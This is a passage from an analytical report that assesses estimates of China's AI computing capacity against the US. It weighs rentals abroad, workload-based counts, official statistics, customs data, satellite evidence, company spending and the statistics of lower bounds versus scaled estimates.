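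Prices make the top of the range look very unlikely. Tencent's reported contract was worth $1.2 billion for about 37,500 H100e. At that price, renting all 9 million would cost $288 billion, or $58 billion a year over five years. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), a SemiAnalysis report, puts the combined capital spending of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu at $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026, a record increase. That is $80 billion a year, and Chinese companies would have to spend almost three-quarters of that amount on top of it for foreign rentals. Renting the amount ChinaTalk estimates would cost $6.6 billion a year, slightly less than the $7 billion that ByteDance alone reportedly budgeted for 2025.

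Everlyn and colleagues expect the data-centre capacity that big Chinese cloud companies lease overseas to double between 2026 and 2029, to nearly 4 gigawatts, which implies about 2 gigawatts in 2026. If filled with Nvidia's newest chips at the density of the Johor campus, that capacity would hold about 2.6 million H100e, though some of it probably holds ordinary servers. The estimate excludes the "hundreds of thousands" of chips that these companies rent from Western clouds, so it isn't a ceiling, but it too is hard to reconcile with 9 million H100e.

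King apparently doesn't deduct the chips that cloud companies keep for their own products, so it would help to know how many there are. Epoch AI finds it "quite unclear" how renting compares with the companies' other uses. Customer records would help even more. According to Stanciuc, the US agency mapping Chinese rentals began doing so after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice, and it may be able to get those records. The quota that Downing reported, which requires at least 51 percent of the business of Nvidia's cloud partners to be non-Chinese, could also lower the ceiling from late 2026. If the quota covered all 9 million H100e and business were proportional to chips, the ceiling would drop to 4.4 million. The reduction would be smaller because the quota doesn't cover Google's own chips.

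### Counting workloads

ChinaTalk's second estimate ignores chip shipments and starts from the work that Chinese AI systems do. ChinaTalk calculates it as follows:

1. Running all of China's chatbots, business services, recommendation systems and so on would take 237,000 H100e working continuously.
2. Chips installed for this work are busy only 55 percent of the time, so China needs 431,000.
3. Training new models takes another 128,000, for a total of about 558,000.
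4. Only 20 percent of all the chips that China has bought are doing anything at a given moment, because others are in transit, newly installed or in reserve. Dividing by 20 percent gives 2.8 million.

The largest item in the first step is business customers, at 50,000 H100e. ChinaTalk started from a report in which OpenAI disclosed that about 200 organisations used more than a trillion tokens a year (a token is a word or part of one) and about 9,000 used more than 10 billion. Those minimums add up to 290 trillion tokens. At 800,000 tokens per H100e per hour, processing them would take about 41,000 H100e running all year. ChinaTalk then added guesses for other American companies and assumed that Chinese businesses use 40 percent as much as American ones.

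Casual users need much less compute. ChinaTalk estimates that 300 million people using about 1,000 tokens a day need only 1,000 H100e. At the compute per token it used for businesses, they would need almost 16,000. Models that need less compute could explain some of the difference, but the gap is large. ChinaTalk puts government surveillance, military and industrial systems at 45,000 H100e combined, and it has the least confidence in that number.

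For training, ChinaTalk took the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model and raised the figure by half, assuming that labs underreport. It used the result to estimate the training runs of about twenty companies and state bodies at 298 million H100e-hours a year. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80 percent utilisation, each chip provides 2,336 hours, so this training needs 128,000 chips.

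These details matter much less than the final 20 percent. Varying that share over ChinaTalk's range of 10 to 30 percent moves the total from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. ChinaTalk writes that each percentage point changes the answer by roughly 186,000 H100e, but that is the average over the whole range. Going from 20 to 21 percent lowers the total by about 130,000, while going from 10 to 11 percent lowers it by about 500,000.

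The last step also seems to count idle time twice. ChinaTalk divided 558,000 chips by 20 percent to get 2.8 million, but the 558,000 already includes idle chips. If 20 percent is the share of all chips in use, the analyst should divide only the busy chips by it. There are 271,000 of those (237,000 plus an average of 34,000 for training), which gives a total of about 1.4 million. For the total to be 2.8 million, less than 10 percent of all chips would have to be busy, which is just below the bottom of ChinaTalk's own range.

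The comparison with the supply-side total is also flawed because that total includes more than a million H100e of rented chips, while the 20 percent is a share of the chips that China has bought. The demand includes workloads that run on rented chips, which aren't part of the purchased fleet.

The two ChinaTalk analysts didn't share their results until both had finished, so neither could adjust an estimate to match the other's. This makes their methods more independent than most in this field, but it doesn't make the demand estimate precise, and its author concedes that both estimates may be "wrong in ways that happen to equalize".

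### China's official statistics

The Chinese government publishes its own total for AI compute. At a press conference on 20 July 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology put the total at 2,185 exaflops (an exaflop is a thousand petaflops) at the end of June, up 177 percent in a year. *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (周 and 唐, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, gives the number format as FP16, meaning 16-bit, as does ITHome's *中国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS，算力设施整体上架率达71.4%* (2026). A state television report with the same title as Xinhua's (古 and 杨, 2026), published the same morning, gives the total but not the format.

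The missing label matters because an H100 performs half as many 16-bit operations per second as 8-bit ones, about 990 trillion. Reading a 16-bit figure as 8-bit therefore halves the answer:

| Date | Exaflops | H100e if 16-bit | H100e if 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.80 million | 0.40 million |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.61 million | 0.80 million |
| June 2026, ministry | 2,185 | 2.21 million | 1.10 million |
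| June 2026, data institute | 2,400 | 2.43 million | 1.21 million |

Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026) quotes a vice minister, Zhang Yunming, giving the figure of 1,590 for the end of 2025. *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), from CCPIT, China's official trade promotion body, gives the same figure, citing a report by the National Data Administration. A ChinaTalk reader mentioned the same number without specifying a format.

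The other official figures show that the 1,590 exaflops must be 16-bit. Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025) reports 788 exaflops for June 2025, and the ministry's 177 percent growth from there gives 2,185, so those two figures use the same format. If the 1,590 were 8-bit, it would equal 795 in 16-bit terms, and China would have added almost nothing in the second half of 2025 and then nearly tripled its compute in six months. The 16-bit reading gives steadier growth, with compute doubling in the first six months and rising 37 percent in the next six.

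*More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes a government plan to reach 300 exaflops of total computing capacity in 2025, measured in 32-bit operations. Comparing that figure with the 1,590 would misleadingly suggest that China reached about five times its target.

The official total is rough even with the format settled. Internet Info Agency (2026) quotes the head of the National Institute of Data Development, who put the June 2026 total at 2.4 million petaflops, 50.9 percent more than at the end of 2025. This implies the same 1,590 exaflops at the start of the year, so the two bodies disagree only about how much China added in six months, by about 217,000 H100e.

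It is unclear exactly what the ministry counts. It reported that 71.4 percent of rack space in the country's computing facilities was occupied. If the 2,185 exaflops included planned capacity for racks that are still empty, the working total could be closer to 1.6 million H100e. ITHome quotes Gao Wen, who directs Pengcheng Laboratory, as saying that 70 percent of China's computing resources are in a database that the National Data Administration uses. Nothing shows that the official total comes from that database, so there is no basis for treating the 70 percent as a coverage rate and dividing the total by 0.7.

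Local figures don't settle the matter either. The Jiangsu provincial government's *Jiangsu’s Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) reports 65.51 exaflops of AI compute at the end of 2025, only 4 percent of the national total. That seems low, because the province claims to rank near the top and ITHome's regional breakdown puts 55.9 percent of China's AI compute in the east, which includes Jiangsu. The province and the ministry may be counting different things.

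Official figures on hardware growth also help check forecasts based on demand. ChinaTalk calculated that if Chinese demand for running models grew fivefold during 2026, China would need about 11 million H100e by the end of the year. At the ministry's growth rate for the first half, China would have about 3 million. Companies can serve much of the extra demand by using their chips more fully and running more efficient models, so token growth is a poor guide to hardware growth.

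### Customs records

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs and production records to estimate China's share of the compute added since 2022 at about 10 percent, including Chinese-made chips. If that share also held at the end of 2025, when worldwide sales had reached about 20 million H100e, China had about 2 million H100e.

This is twice the share that Epoch AI estimated Chinese companies owned. Much of the difference probably comes from smuggled chips, which the ownership estimate left out. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e would add about 3 percentage points.

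Smuggled chips can appear in Chinese customs data even when the exporting country has no record of them. Juniewicz found a $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of server trade. If all of the unexplained servers were AI servers, that would buy about 180,000 H100e at the average price in the Supermicro case, or a little over a quarter of the 660,000. The gap supports the claim that smuggling was substantial, but it covers only one route and can't confirm the total.

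Customs data is independent of Nvidia's accounts, but converting dollar values into chip counts requires assumptions about prices and models. Customs data also omits Huawei chips that go from a Chinese factory to a Chinese data centre. Epoch AI needs production figures for those chips, and these figures are as uncertain as any other estimate of Huawei's output.

### From cooling towers to chips

Satellite images show installed hardware regardless of who sold it. Cottier and Bye studied a Huawei campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. They excluded the northern zone because it has very few cooling towers, and AI servers use so much power that they need far more cooling. They estimated a capacity of 286 megawatts from the type, size and number of cooling units on the four finished buildings outside that zone.

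They then looked for signs that the buildings were running, and found them at three of the four. One image shows what looks like water vapour above a cooling tower, and others show coloured ghost images around the fan blades, which appear when fans are moving. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the site's entry in its data-centre database, assumes that about 76 percent of the racks are occupied, based on a figure for the surrounding district, and estimates the power in use at 170 megawatts.

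To convert power into chips, Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei installed the models it had been selling about four months earlier. This gave 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, equal to 81,000 H100e, with a 90 percent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The estimate depends heavily on the type of chip. Horinger has about 480 H100e per megawatt, while the newest buildings at the Johor campus, which use Nvidia chips, have about 1,300. Applying the Johor ratio to Horinger would give 221,000 H100e.

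The megawatt figure is independent of chip sales, but the chip mix isn't, because it comes from Epoch AI's own estimates of Huawei's sales. Those estimates put cumulative 910C sales at 907,000 by March 2026, so Horinger would hold about 11 percent of them, which is plausible for one of the country's largest AI sites. This check could have exposed an estimate as low as 100,000, because Horinger alone would then hold about all of the chips sold, but it can't distinguish between 700,000 and 1.1 million.

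Horinger is more useful as a check on the ministry's total. State television reported that China had 52 AI facilities with more than 10,000 chips each in June 2026. If those facilities held all of the ministry's 2.21 million H100e, they would average about 42,000 each. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger had only 41,000 in June, before its third building opened. Either smaller facilities hold a lot of China's AI compute or the ministry's count is too high.

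A comparison with the city's statistics is less helpful. 廉 (2026), writing in a newspaper of the National Bureau of Statistics, credits Hohhot, the city that includes Horinger, with more than 125,000 petaflops, 96 percent of it for AI. That is 121,000 H100e if the figure is 16-bit, or 61,000 if it is 8-bit. Both exceed Epoch AI's estimate of 41,000 H100e for the Huawei campus in June, and the city could have other AI sites, so the city's figure is consistent with that estimate whichever format the city used.

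Adding up buildings across the country is much harder. Everlyn and colleagues write that published estimates of Chinese data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. They count over 24 gigawatts across more than 1,000 facilities, but that includes ordinary data centres. At Horinger's density, the ministry's total for June would need about 4.6 gigawatts, a fifth of the 24. Filling all 24 gigawatts would take over 11 million H100e. If 24 gigawatts were the highest published estimate, the lowest would be 1.6, with room for only about 760,000 H100e. Until analysts separate AI buildings from the rest, national capacity is a poor test of chip estimates.

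SemiAnalysis has also used power to measure smuggling. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. That would be a million H100e at 1,500 watts per H100, or nearly 2 million at the density of the newest Johor buildings. Epoch AI's median is 660,000, but it only covers chips smuggled through the end of 2025, and *No Red Flags* was written almost a year later. The two figures are compatible if smugglers brought in many more chips in 2026 or if Epoch AI's median was too low.

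### When agreement is evidence

Several of these sources give similar answers for the compute inside China at the end of 2025:

| Estimate | H100e | Main inputs |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk's supply count, without rentals | 1.8 million | Company filings, Epoch AI's import and Huawei figures, smuggling models |
| Epoch AI, including smuggling | 1.8 to 2.0 million | Epoch AI's sales and smuggling estimates |
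| 10 percent of worldwide sales | 2.0 million | Customs and production records, Epoch AI's sales estimates |
| Chinese ministry, read as 16-bit | 1.6 million | Official statistics |

The Epoch AI range comes from two remarks in its smuggling report. The first is that 660,000 H100e is "roughly a third" of China's compute, which implies a total of 2 million. The second is that the nearly 300,000 in known cases is about a quarter of what China acquired legally or made itself, which implies about 1.1 million before smuggling and 1.8 million with it.

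The first three rows depend heavily on Epoch AI's data, so their agreement is weak evidence. If Epoch AI had overestimated Huawei's sales, both its total and ChinaTalk's would be too high. ChinaTalk follows Epoch AI's definition of an H100e, so comparing their totals can't reveal a flaw in that definition. The Federal Reserve chart of Chinese computing clusters also lists Epoch AI as its source.

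Shared errors also limit what an analyst gains by averaging. If two estimates have the same standard error σ and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of their average is

σ × √((1 + ρ) ÷ 2)

With unrelated errors, averaging reduces the uncertainty by 29 percent. With a correlation of 0.8, it reduces it by only 5 percent.

The ministry's figure is better evidence because it doesn't seem to come from Epoch AI, and it could easily have been 500,000 or 5 million. It is about 12 percent below ChinaTalk's count for chips in China, which is good support for a total around 1.5 to 2 million. But it doesn't show how many of those chips were smuggled, and it can't be used to check ChinaTalk's million rented H100e, which are abroad.

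Two estimates can also agree more closely than their uncertainty would predict. When ChinaTalk published its demand estimate of 2.8 million, its supply count was about 2.7 million, a difference of 4 percent. The ranges are roughly 1.9 to 5.6 million for demand and 1.8 to 4.8 million for supply. If both are 90 percent intervals around the right answer and the errors are unrelated, the two estimates would come that close only about one time in fifteen, so the match was mostly luck. Counting idle time only once lowers the demand estimate to 1.4 million, with a range of 0.9 to 2.7 million. That range still overlaps with the one for supply, and estimates this rough can't show closer agreement than that.

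## Estimates for single companies and comparisons with the United States

Little can be inferred from China's total about how much compute any one company has, and there is much less public evidence about individual companies. Nvidia's accounts show roughly how much it sold to China but not which developers got the chips. Smuggling cases identify brokers and shell companies more often than the final user. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* gives separate estimates for the American technology giants but groups all Chinese customers together.

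Some mistakes that don't affect a national total also matter for estimates of single companies. If an analyst credits ByteDance with a cluster of 50,000 H100e that Alibaba uses, China's total is still right, but the figures for both companies are wrong.

The best evidence would be the companies' own accounts. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), disclosed their compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot publish no such accounts.

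### Turning spending into compute

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, collected the figures from the listing documents. MiniMax spent $141 million on compute for research and development in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June 2025. Epoch AI has a simple formula for turning spending on rented chips into compute:

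H100e = spending per year ÷ (price of one H100e for an hour × 8,760 hours)

Denain and Wu assume that renting an H800, which counts as one H100e, costs between $1.50 and $3.00 an hour. At $2.12, near the middle of that range, a chip costs about $18,600 a year, so MiniMax's $141 million would rent 7,600 H100e. The full price range gives 5,400 to 10,700. Z.ai's spending would rent about 11,600 H100e, with a range of 8,200 to 16,400.

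Both figures leave out the chips that serve customers. Z.ai's also leaves out hardware the company owns, because its prospectus reports only fees paid to outside providers. Denain and Wu think Z.ai rents most of its research hardware, so the omission is probably small.

The formula also gives an average for the period, which is too low for the end of it if the company is growing. Epoch AI had to deal with this when it estimated how much compute Anthropic had at the end of 2024. Anthropic reportedly spent $2.5 billion on cloud compute that year and $6.8 billion the next. At $1.95 per H100e-hour, $2.5 billion pays for an average of 146,000 H100e. To get a figure for 31 December, Epoch AI fitted a growth curve to the two annual totals and found that Anthropic was spending at a rate of $3.58 billion a year by then:

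$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760) = 209,000 H100e

The 90 percent interval is 145,000 to 298,000. The year-end figure is 43 percent higher than the average for 2024, and a similar gap is likely for any company whose spending is growing that fast.

OpenAI has disclosed how much electrical power its compute uses, which allows a rare check on estimates made from spending. For the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates 1.64 million H100e from OpenAI's spending and 1.74 million from its power use. For the end of 2024, the estimate from spending is 506,000, about a third higher than the 384,000 estimated from power. Estimates for Chinese companies are likely to be less accurate, because their prices are less well known and there is usually no power figure for comparison.

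Comparing two companies' spending directly is even riskier. Anthropic spent 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025, but OpenAI told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had about three-quarters as much power capacity. Epoch AI suggests several explanations, including cheaper chips and growth late in the year.

According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Anthropic's $6.8 billion is about 19 times the $357 million in the two companies' listing documents, but these figures are not directly comparable because the $6.8 billion includes the cost of serving customers, while the $357 million covers only research and development, and over earlier periods.

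### Companies that publish no accounts

For a company that publishes its models but not its spending, an analyst can start from the models. Denain and Wu's formula for the cost of a training run first works out the chip-hours:

chip-hours = total operations ÷ (the chip's peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the developer achieves in practice. Denain and Wu assume it is 15 to 35 percent for most training. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's R1 model, including its base model, V3, took 4 × 10²⁴ operations. At Denain and Wu's 8-bit speed for an H800 (1.513 × 10¹⁵ operations per second) and 25 percent utilisation, this would take 2.9 million chip-hours, close to the 2.788 million that DeepSeek disclosed for V3 alone.

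The 2.9 million chip-hours are equivalent to only about 340 chips running for a year. Developers use most of their research compute for experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models accounted for 22.6 percent of research and development spending on compute at MiniMax, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 9.6 percent at OpenAI. If DeepSeek's share was in that range, developing R1 would have taken the equivalent of 1,500 to 3,500 chips running for a year. That excludes the compute DeepSeek needed for its other models and for serving users.

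Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* models a fleet of 16,000 Huawei Ascend chips serving DeepSeek's traffic. It suggests that one Nvidia B300 can do the work of three to five Ascends when running models, which would make the fleet equivalent to 3,200 to 5,300 B300s. Its estimate of 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day is for what the chips could realistically process, not DeepSeek's actual traffic.

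Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), it expects that interval to stretch to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute. If the pace of releases were proportional to compute, at least half of Moonshot's compute would be abroad. The relationship surely isn't exactly proportional, so the expected slowdown is weak evidence for a particular share, but decent evidence that Moonshot relies heavily on rented compute.

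### Projections for the end of 2026

Pilz and Khan (2026), in *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*, a December report for the Institute for Progress, estimate the compute of individual Chinese developers despite these gaps. Their unit is the B300e, and the last column converts it at 2.27 H100e:

| Developer | Projection for the end of 2026 (B300e) | 80 percent interval (B300e) | H100e |
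|---|---|---|---|
| Seed, ByteDance's AI research division | 350,000 | 180,000 to 690,000 | 795,000 |
| DeepSeek | 35,000 | 20,000 to 64,000 | 79,000 |
| Average of the top five Chinese developers | 130,000 | – | 295,000 |
| Average of leading US developers | 1,370,000 | – | 3,110,000 |

The ratio between the two averages is about 10 to 1, with a range of 6 to 18.

DeepSeek gets a central estimate and an interval, as Seed does, although very little about its compute is public. Given that, DeepSeek's interval seems a little narrow. Its top is 3.2 times its bottom, compared with 3.8 times for Seed. Seed's estimate could change substantially because of a single site. The forecast of 250,000 B300e for the Johor cluster equals more than two-thirds of Seed's total, and ByteDance may use some of that cluster for other things.

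These are also 80 percent intervals, while Epoch AI and ChinaTalk publish 90 percent intervals, which are wider for the same uncertainty. If the estimate for Seed is roughly lognormal, its 90 percent interval would be about 150,000 to 830,000.

The tenfold difference between Seed and DeepSeek is plausible, because a company that doesn't rent clusters abroad is limited to the chips it can get in China. TechSpot reports that Alibaba and ByteDance do part of their large-scale training on clusters outside China, and describes DeepSeek as an exception.

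Compute varies widely among the five Chinese developers. Their average of 130,000 B300e implies a total of 650,000, and Seed accounts for more than half of it. The other four average about 75,000. The average US developer has 10 times as much compute as the average Chinese developer, but only 4 times as much as Seed and 39 times as much as DeepSeek.

Pilz and Khan also estimate that Chinese companies have 670,000 B300e of compute abroad. King's estimate of overseas rentals is also 670,000, but in H100e, so the matching numbers do not confirm each other. Pilz and Khan's figure is equivalent to 1.5 to 1.7 million H100e, well over twice King's. It is also a projection for the end of 2026, while King was writing in May.

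ChinaTalk's estimate for remote access is a better comparison. It had a median of 1,026,000 H100e in April and an interval reaching 1.8 million. Pilz and Khan's figure is within that interval, and some growth over the rest of the year would account for much of its difference from the median.

### What is known about the US side

The US figures in such comparisons rest on much better evidence. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has estimates for five developers at the end of 2025:

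| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

All five developers are American. The explorer included no Chinese developers when it launched in September 2026, although Epoch AI considers the leading ones within its scope. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that this mostly reflects how far Epoch AI's research has got, since its staff know the US industry better. Epoch AI also believes that these five had the most compute of any AI developers in the world.

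The medians average 1.23 million H100e. Pilz and Khan's US average for a year later is about 2.5 times as high, which is believable given that OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending in 2026.

The estimates for Google and Meta cover only the compute that goes to their AI labs. Epoch AI's median for all the compute Google owned at the end of 2025 was 4.98 million H100e, three times its figure for DeepMind. About 30 percent of Google's chips weren't running yet, and the rest also had to serve cloud customers, advertising and other products. Comparing Seed with all of Google would therefore exaggerate the gap, and comparing all of ByteDance with DeepMind would understate it.

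### Comparing a floor with a central estimate

A more common error is to take a Chinese figure from public reports and divide it into a central estimate for the United States. If the Chinese reports are accurate but capture only a share *c* of the true total, then:

apparent ratio = US compute ÷ (*c* × Chinese compute) = true ratio ÷ *c*

So the comparison overstates the gap by a factor of one over the coverage rate.

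Suppose a US developer has 1.2 million H100e and a Chinese rival has 200,000, a ratio of 6 to 1. If journalists have found only a quarter of the Chinese company's compute, its reported total is 50,000 H100e and the ratio appears to be 24 to 1, four times the true ratio.

An analyst who knew that the coverage rate was 25 percent could correct an apparent ratio of 24 to 1 by multiplying it by 0.25. But if the rate could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent, the true ratio could be anywhere from 2.4 to 19.

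Public reports can cover far less than a quarter of a single company's compute. The strict lower bound for ByteDance's overseas rentals in May 2026 was the roughly 2,000 B200s it rented from Nscale in Norway. Dividing Pilz and Khan's US average by that number would give a ratio of almost 700 to 1, while using their estimate for Seed gives 4 to 1. The error is easy to spot for ByteDance, which is widely known to have more chips, but it could easily go unnoticed for a less familiar company.

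Using floors for both countries reduces the error but doesn't remove it, because reports about US companies are more complete. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Amazon had installed 470,000 H100e for Anthropic at one campus in Indiana by the end of 2025, about 40 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate for Anthropic. If reports covered 40 percent of the US developer's compute in the example above, its floor would be 480,000, and the ratio of the two floors would be 9.6 to 1. That is closer to the true ratio than 24 to 1 but still 60 percent too high.

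Comparing the Indiana campus with a central estimate for a Chinese company would instead understate Anthropic's lead by more than half.

To get an upper bound on the ratio of US to Chinese compute, one must divide an upper bound for the US company by a lower bound for the Chinese one. If a US central estimate is used instead, the true ratio could be higher than the result, because the US company may have more compute than the central estimate.

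### Ratios from 6 to 11

Two careful central estimates can still give different ratios, depending on what they count. Pilz and Khan calculate several:

| What the ratio compares | US to China |
|---|---|
| Compute located in each country | 11 to 1 |
| Compute used by each country's companies | 8.1 to 1 |
| Average compute of the top developers | 10 to 1 |
| Memory bandwidth of the top five developers | 6.2 to 1 |

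The ratio is lower by user than by location because Chinese companies rent a lot of compute abroad. If the US total were the same in both rows, Chinese companies would be using 36 percent more compute than there is in China. The true figure is probably higher, since American companies also use data centres in other countries, which raises the ratio by user. King writes that cloud rentals could already be boosting China's compute by over 60 percent. Her 670,000 H100e is about 60 percent of 1.1 million, which is close to what Epoch AI's figures imply China had bought legally or made itself by the end of 2025. Adding smuggled chips to that base would lower the percentage.

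The memory bandwidth row suggests that Chinese developers' chips have about 1.6 times as much bandwidth per unit of processing power as American developers' chips. As with the H20, the extra bandwidth helps mainly with running models, where the Chinese disadvantage is probably closer to 6 to 1. The 10 to 1 ratio is the better guide to which country's developers can train larger models.

Other published ratios mostly fall within this range. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the US advantage at 9 to 1. *America and China* (2026), Dan Wang's essay for the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency, puts it at roughly 7 to 1. The two estimates may differ only because they count different things, and the gap between them is small compared with the range of 6 to 18 for Pilz and Khan's ratio for developers.

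A ratio derived from China's share of world compute compares China with the rest of the world, not just the United States. ChinaTalk's estimate that China has access to an eighth of the world's compute implies a ratio of 7 to 1, but the United States has only part of the other seven-eighths, so its own advantage would be smaller.

Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry. For the end of 2025, this is about right if we count only compute located in China, where the best estimates are 1.5 to 2 million H100e, compared with a median estimate of 1.74 million for OpenAI. But OpenAI rents nearly all of its compute, so it makes more sense to also count what Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's total includes this rented compute and comes to 2.8 million H100e. OpenAI has about 60 percent as much.

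Revenue is a poor substitute for any of these ratios. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Because this compares six companies with two, the average American company in the comparison earns 30 times as much as the average Chinese one. If the compute gap between companies is about 10 to 1, as in Pilz and Khan, Chinese firms earn much less from each chip, and estimating their compute from their revenue would greatly underestimate it.

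The ratio by user is also the one that US policy can change fastest. If the new rule on remote access ended all Chinese rentals abroad, Chinese companies would have only the compute inside China. By Pilz and Khan's figures, the ratio by user would then rise from 8.1:1 to at least 11:1 without any chips moving, if American companies kept using as much compute as before.

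## Which figure to report, and how to word it

A lower bound needs few assumptions, and a reader can check it line by line, but it is too low by an unknown amount. A point estimate is an attempt at the true total, but it depends on guesses such as the coverage rate. Which one to report depends on how good those guesses are and what the reader wants to know.

### Stronger assumptions, less credible answers

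The economist Charles Manski calls this trade-off the law of decreasing credibility. The stronger the assumptions behind a conclusion, the less credible it is. The law is central to his work on partial identification, the study of what can be learned from incomplete data before adding assumptions to fill the gaps.

Suppose 80 percent of the people in a sample answer a survey, and 60 percent of those have jobs, which is 48 percent of the whole sample. The employment rate is then 48 percent if none of the people who didn't answer have jobs, and 68 percent if they all do. To give a single number, an analyst has to assume something about the people who didn't answer. Assuming they resemble the people who did gives 60 percent, but the survey can't show whether that is true.

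Estimates of compute have the same structure, except that a total has no natural maximum. Take a reported sum of 300,000 H100e, and suppose that all the reported chips are real. Adding assumptions one at a time narrows the answer:

| What the analyst assumes about coverage | Total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | At least 300,000 |
| It is at least 10 percent | 300,000 to 3 million |
| It is between 15 and 50 percent | 600,000 to 2 million |
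| It is exactly 25 percent | 1.2 million |

To give a 90 percent interval, the analyst has to assume how likely each coverage rate is, in addition to which rates are possible. Publishing the whole series of figures, with the assumption each one adds, lets readers use the last figure whose assumptions they accept.

### When scaling up beats the floor

Call the true total T, the true coverage rate p, and the analyst's assumed rate q. The reported sum is pT, so it falls short of the total by (1 − p)T. Dividing it by q gives an estimate of pT ÷ q. If q is lower than p, this estimate is too high by (p ÷ q − 1)T. It is closer to the truth than the floor if

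p ÷ q − 1 < 1 − p

which rearranges to

q > p ÷ (2 − p)

If q is higher than p but below 100 percent, the estimate lies between the floor and the true figure, so it is more accurate than the floor.

For a true coverage rate of 25 percent, q has to be above one seventh, or about 14 percent. With a reported sum of 300,000 H100e, the true total is 1.2 million, and the errors are:

| Assumed coverage | Estimate (H100e) | Error (H100e) |
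|---|---|---|
| 100% (the floor itself) | 300,000 | 900,000 too low |
| 50% | 600,000 | 600,000 too low |
| 25% | 1,200,000 | None |
| 20% | 1,500,000 | 300,000 too high |
| 14.3% (one seventh) | 2,100,000 | 900,000 too high |
| 10% | 3,000,000 | 1,800,000 too high |

An analyst doesn't know the true detection rate, p, but scaling up with an assumed rate of 25 percent gives a closer estimate than the floor whenever p is below 40 percent. Epoch AI's model of smuggling has a median detection rate of about 25 percent and a range of 10 to 60 percent. If that distribution is right and lognormal, there is about an 80 percent chance that p is below 40 percent. Scaling up is therefore likely to be more accurate than reporting the floor for smuggling, but this is far from certain.

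Dividing the reported total by an assumed coverage rate is less likely to improve on the floor when reports already cover most of the total. If the true coverage rate is 80 percent, the analyst has to assume at least 67 percent to get closer to the true total than the floor does. For a well-documented channel such as legal imports, a floor plus a small allowance for gaps is usually better than a multiplier.

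The result also depends on how one measures the error. In the table, an assumed rate of 10 percent gives an estimate 2.5 times the true total, while the floor is a quarter of it. The estimate is therefore closer as a ratio, even though it misses by twice as many chips. Measured by ratio, the estimate is better than the floor whenever the assumed rate q exceeds p squared, which is 6.25 percent here.

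Overstating the total can also do more harm than understating it, for example in a public accusation against a company. If each H100e of overstatement does three times as much harm as one of understatement, q has to be above 20 percent instead of 14.

### Floors and trends

Suppose that Chinese companies have 1 million H100e in each of two years, and that coverage rises from 20 to 40 percent. The floor doubles from 200,000 to 400,000 H100e even though compute has not changed. If compute had fallen by a quarter, the floor would still have risen by half, to 300,000.

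The share of smuggling that is detected may soon change a lot. *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (정, 2026), a report for the Korean news site iNews24, describes a US plan to increase the number of export control officers abroad. There were eight in 2025, and there should be 20 by the end of 2026 and 65 a year later if Congress approves the budget. If detected smuggling rose in proportion to staff, it would more than triple during 2027 even if the trade itself didn't change. The increase probably won't be proportional, but a rise in detected smuggling that year will be weak evidence that smuggling grew.

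Public reports could capture a smaller share of overseas rentals. While renting was legal, cloud companies had good reasons to tell investors about their Chinese customers, or at least to list the revenue. Now that many rentals need a licence, some deals may continue in secret. If they do, a shorter list of known deals in 2027 would be partly due to better concealment.

Delays in uncovering smuggling also distort trends. US prosecutors charged the Supermicro employees in March 2026 over shipments from earlier years. Cases about 2025 will keep emerging for a while, so a chart of known smuggling by year of shipment will nearly always seem to show a recent decline. Sorting cases by year of indictment is no better, because the chart would then mainly track prosecutors' work.

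Searching the same kind of records in the same way each year would help to measure growth. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) states whose contracts the organisation searched and for which dates, so someone could repeat the search for the following six and a half months. If the second search found 112 restricted chips instead of 56, that would be decent evidence of growth, although sellers might also have become better or worse at hiding them.

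### Matching the figure to the question

A floor can settle whether the total is at least some amount, but never whether it is less. A ceiling does the reverse. For overseas rentals in the spring of 2026:

| Question | Figure needed | Answer |
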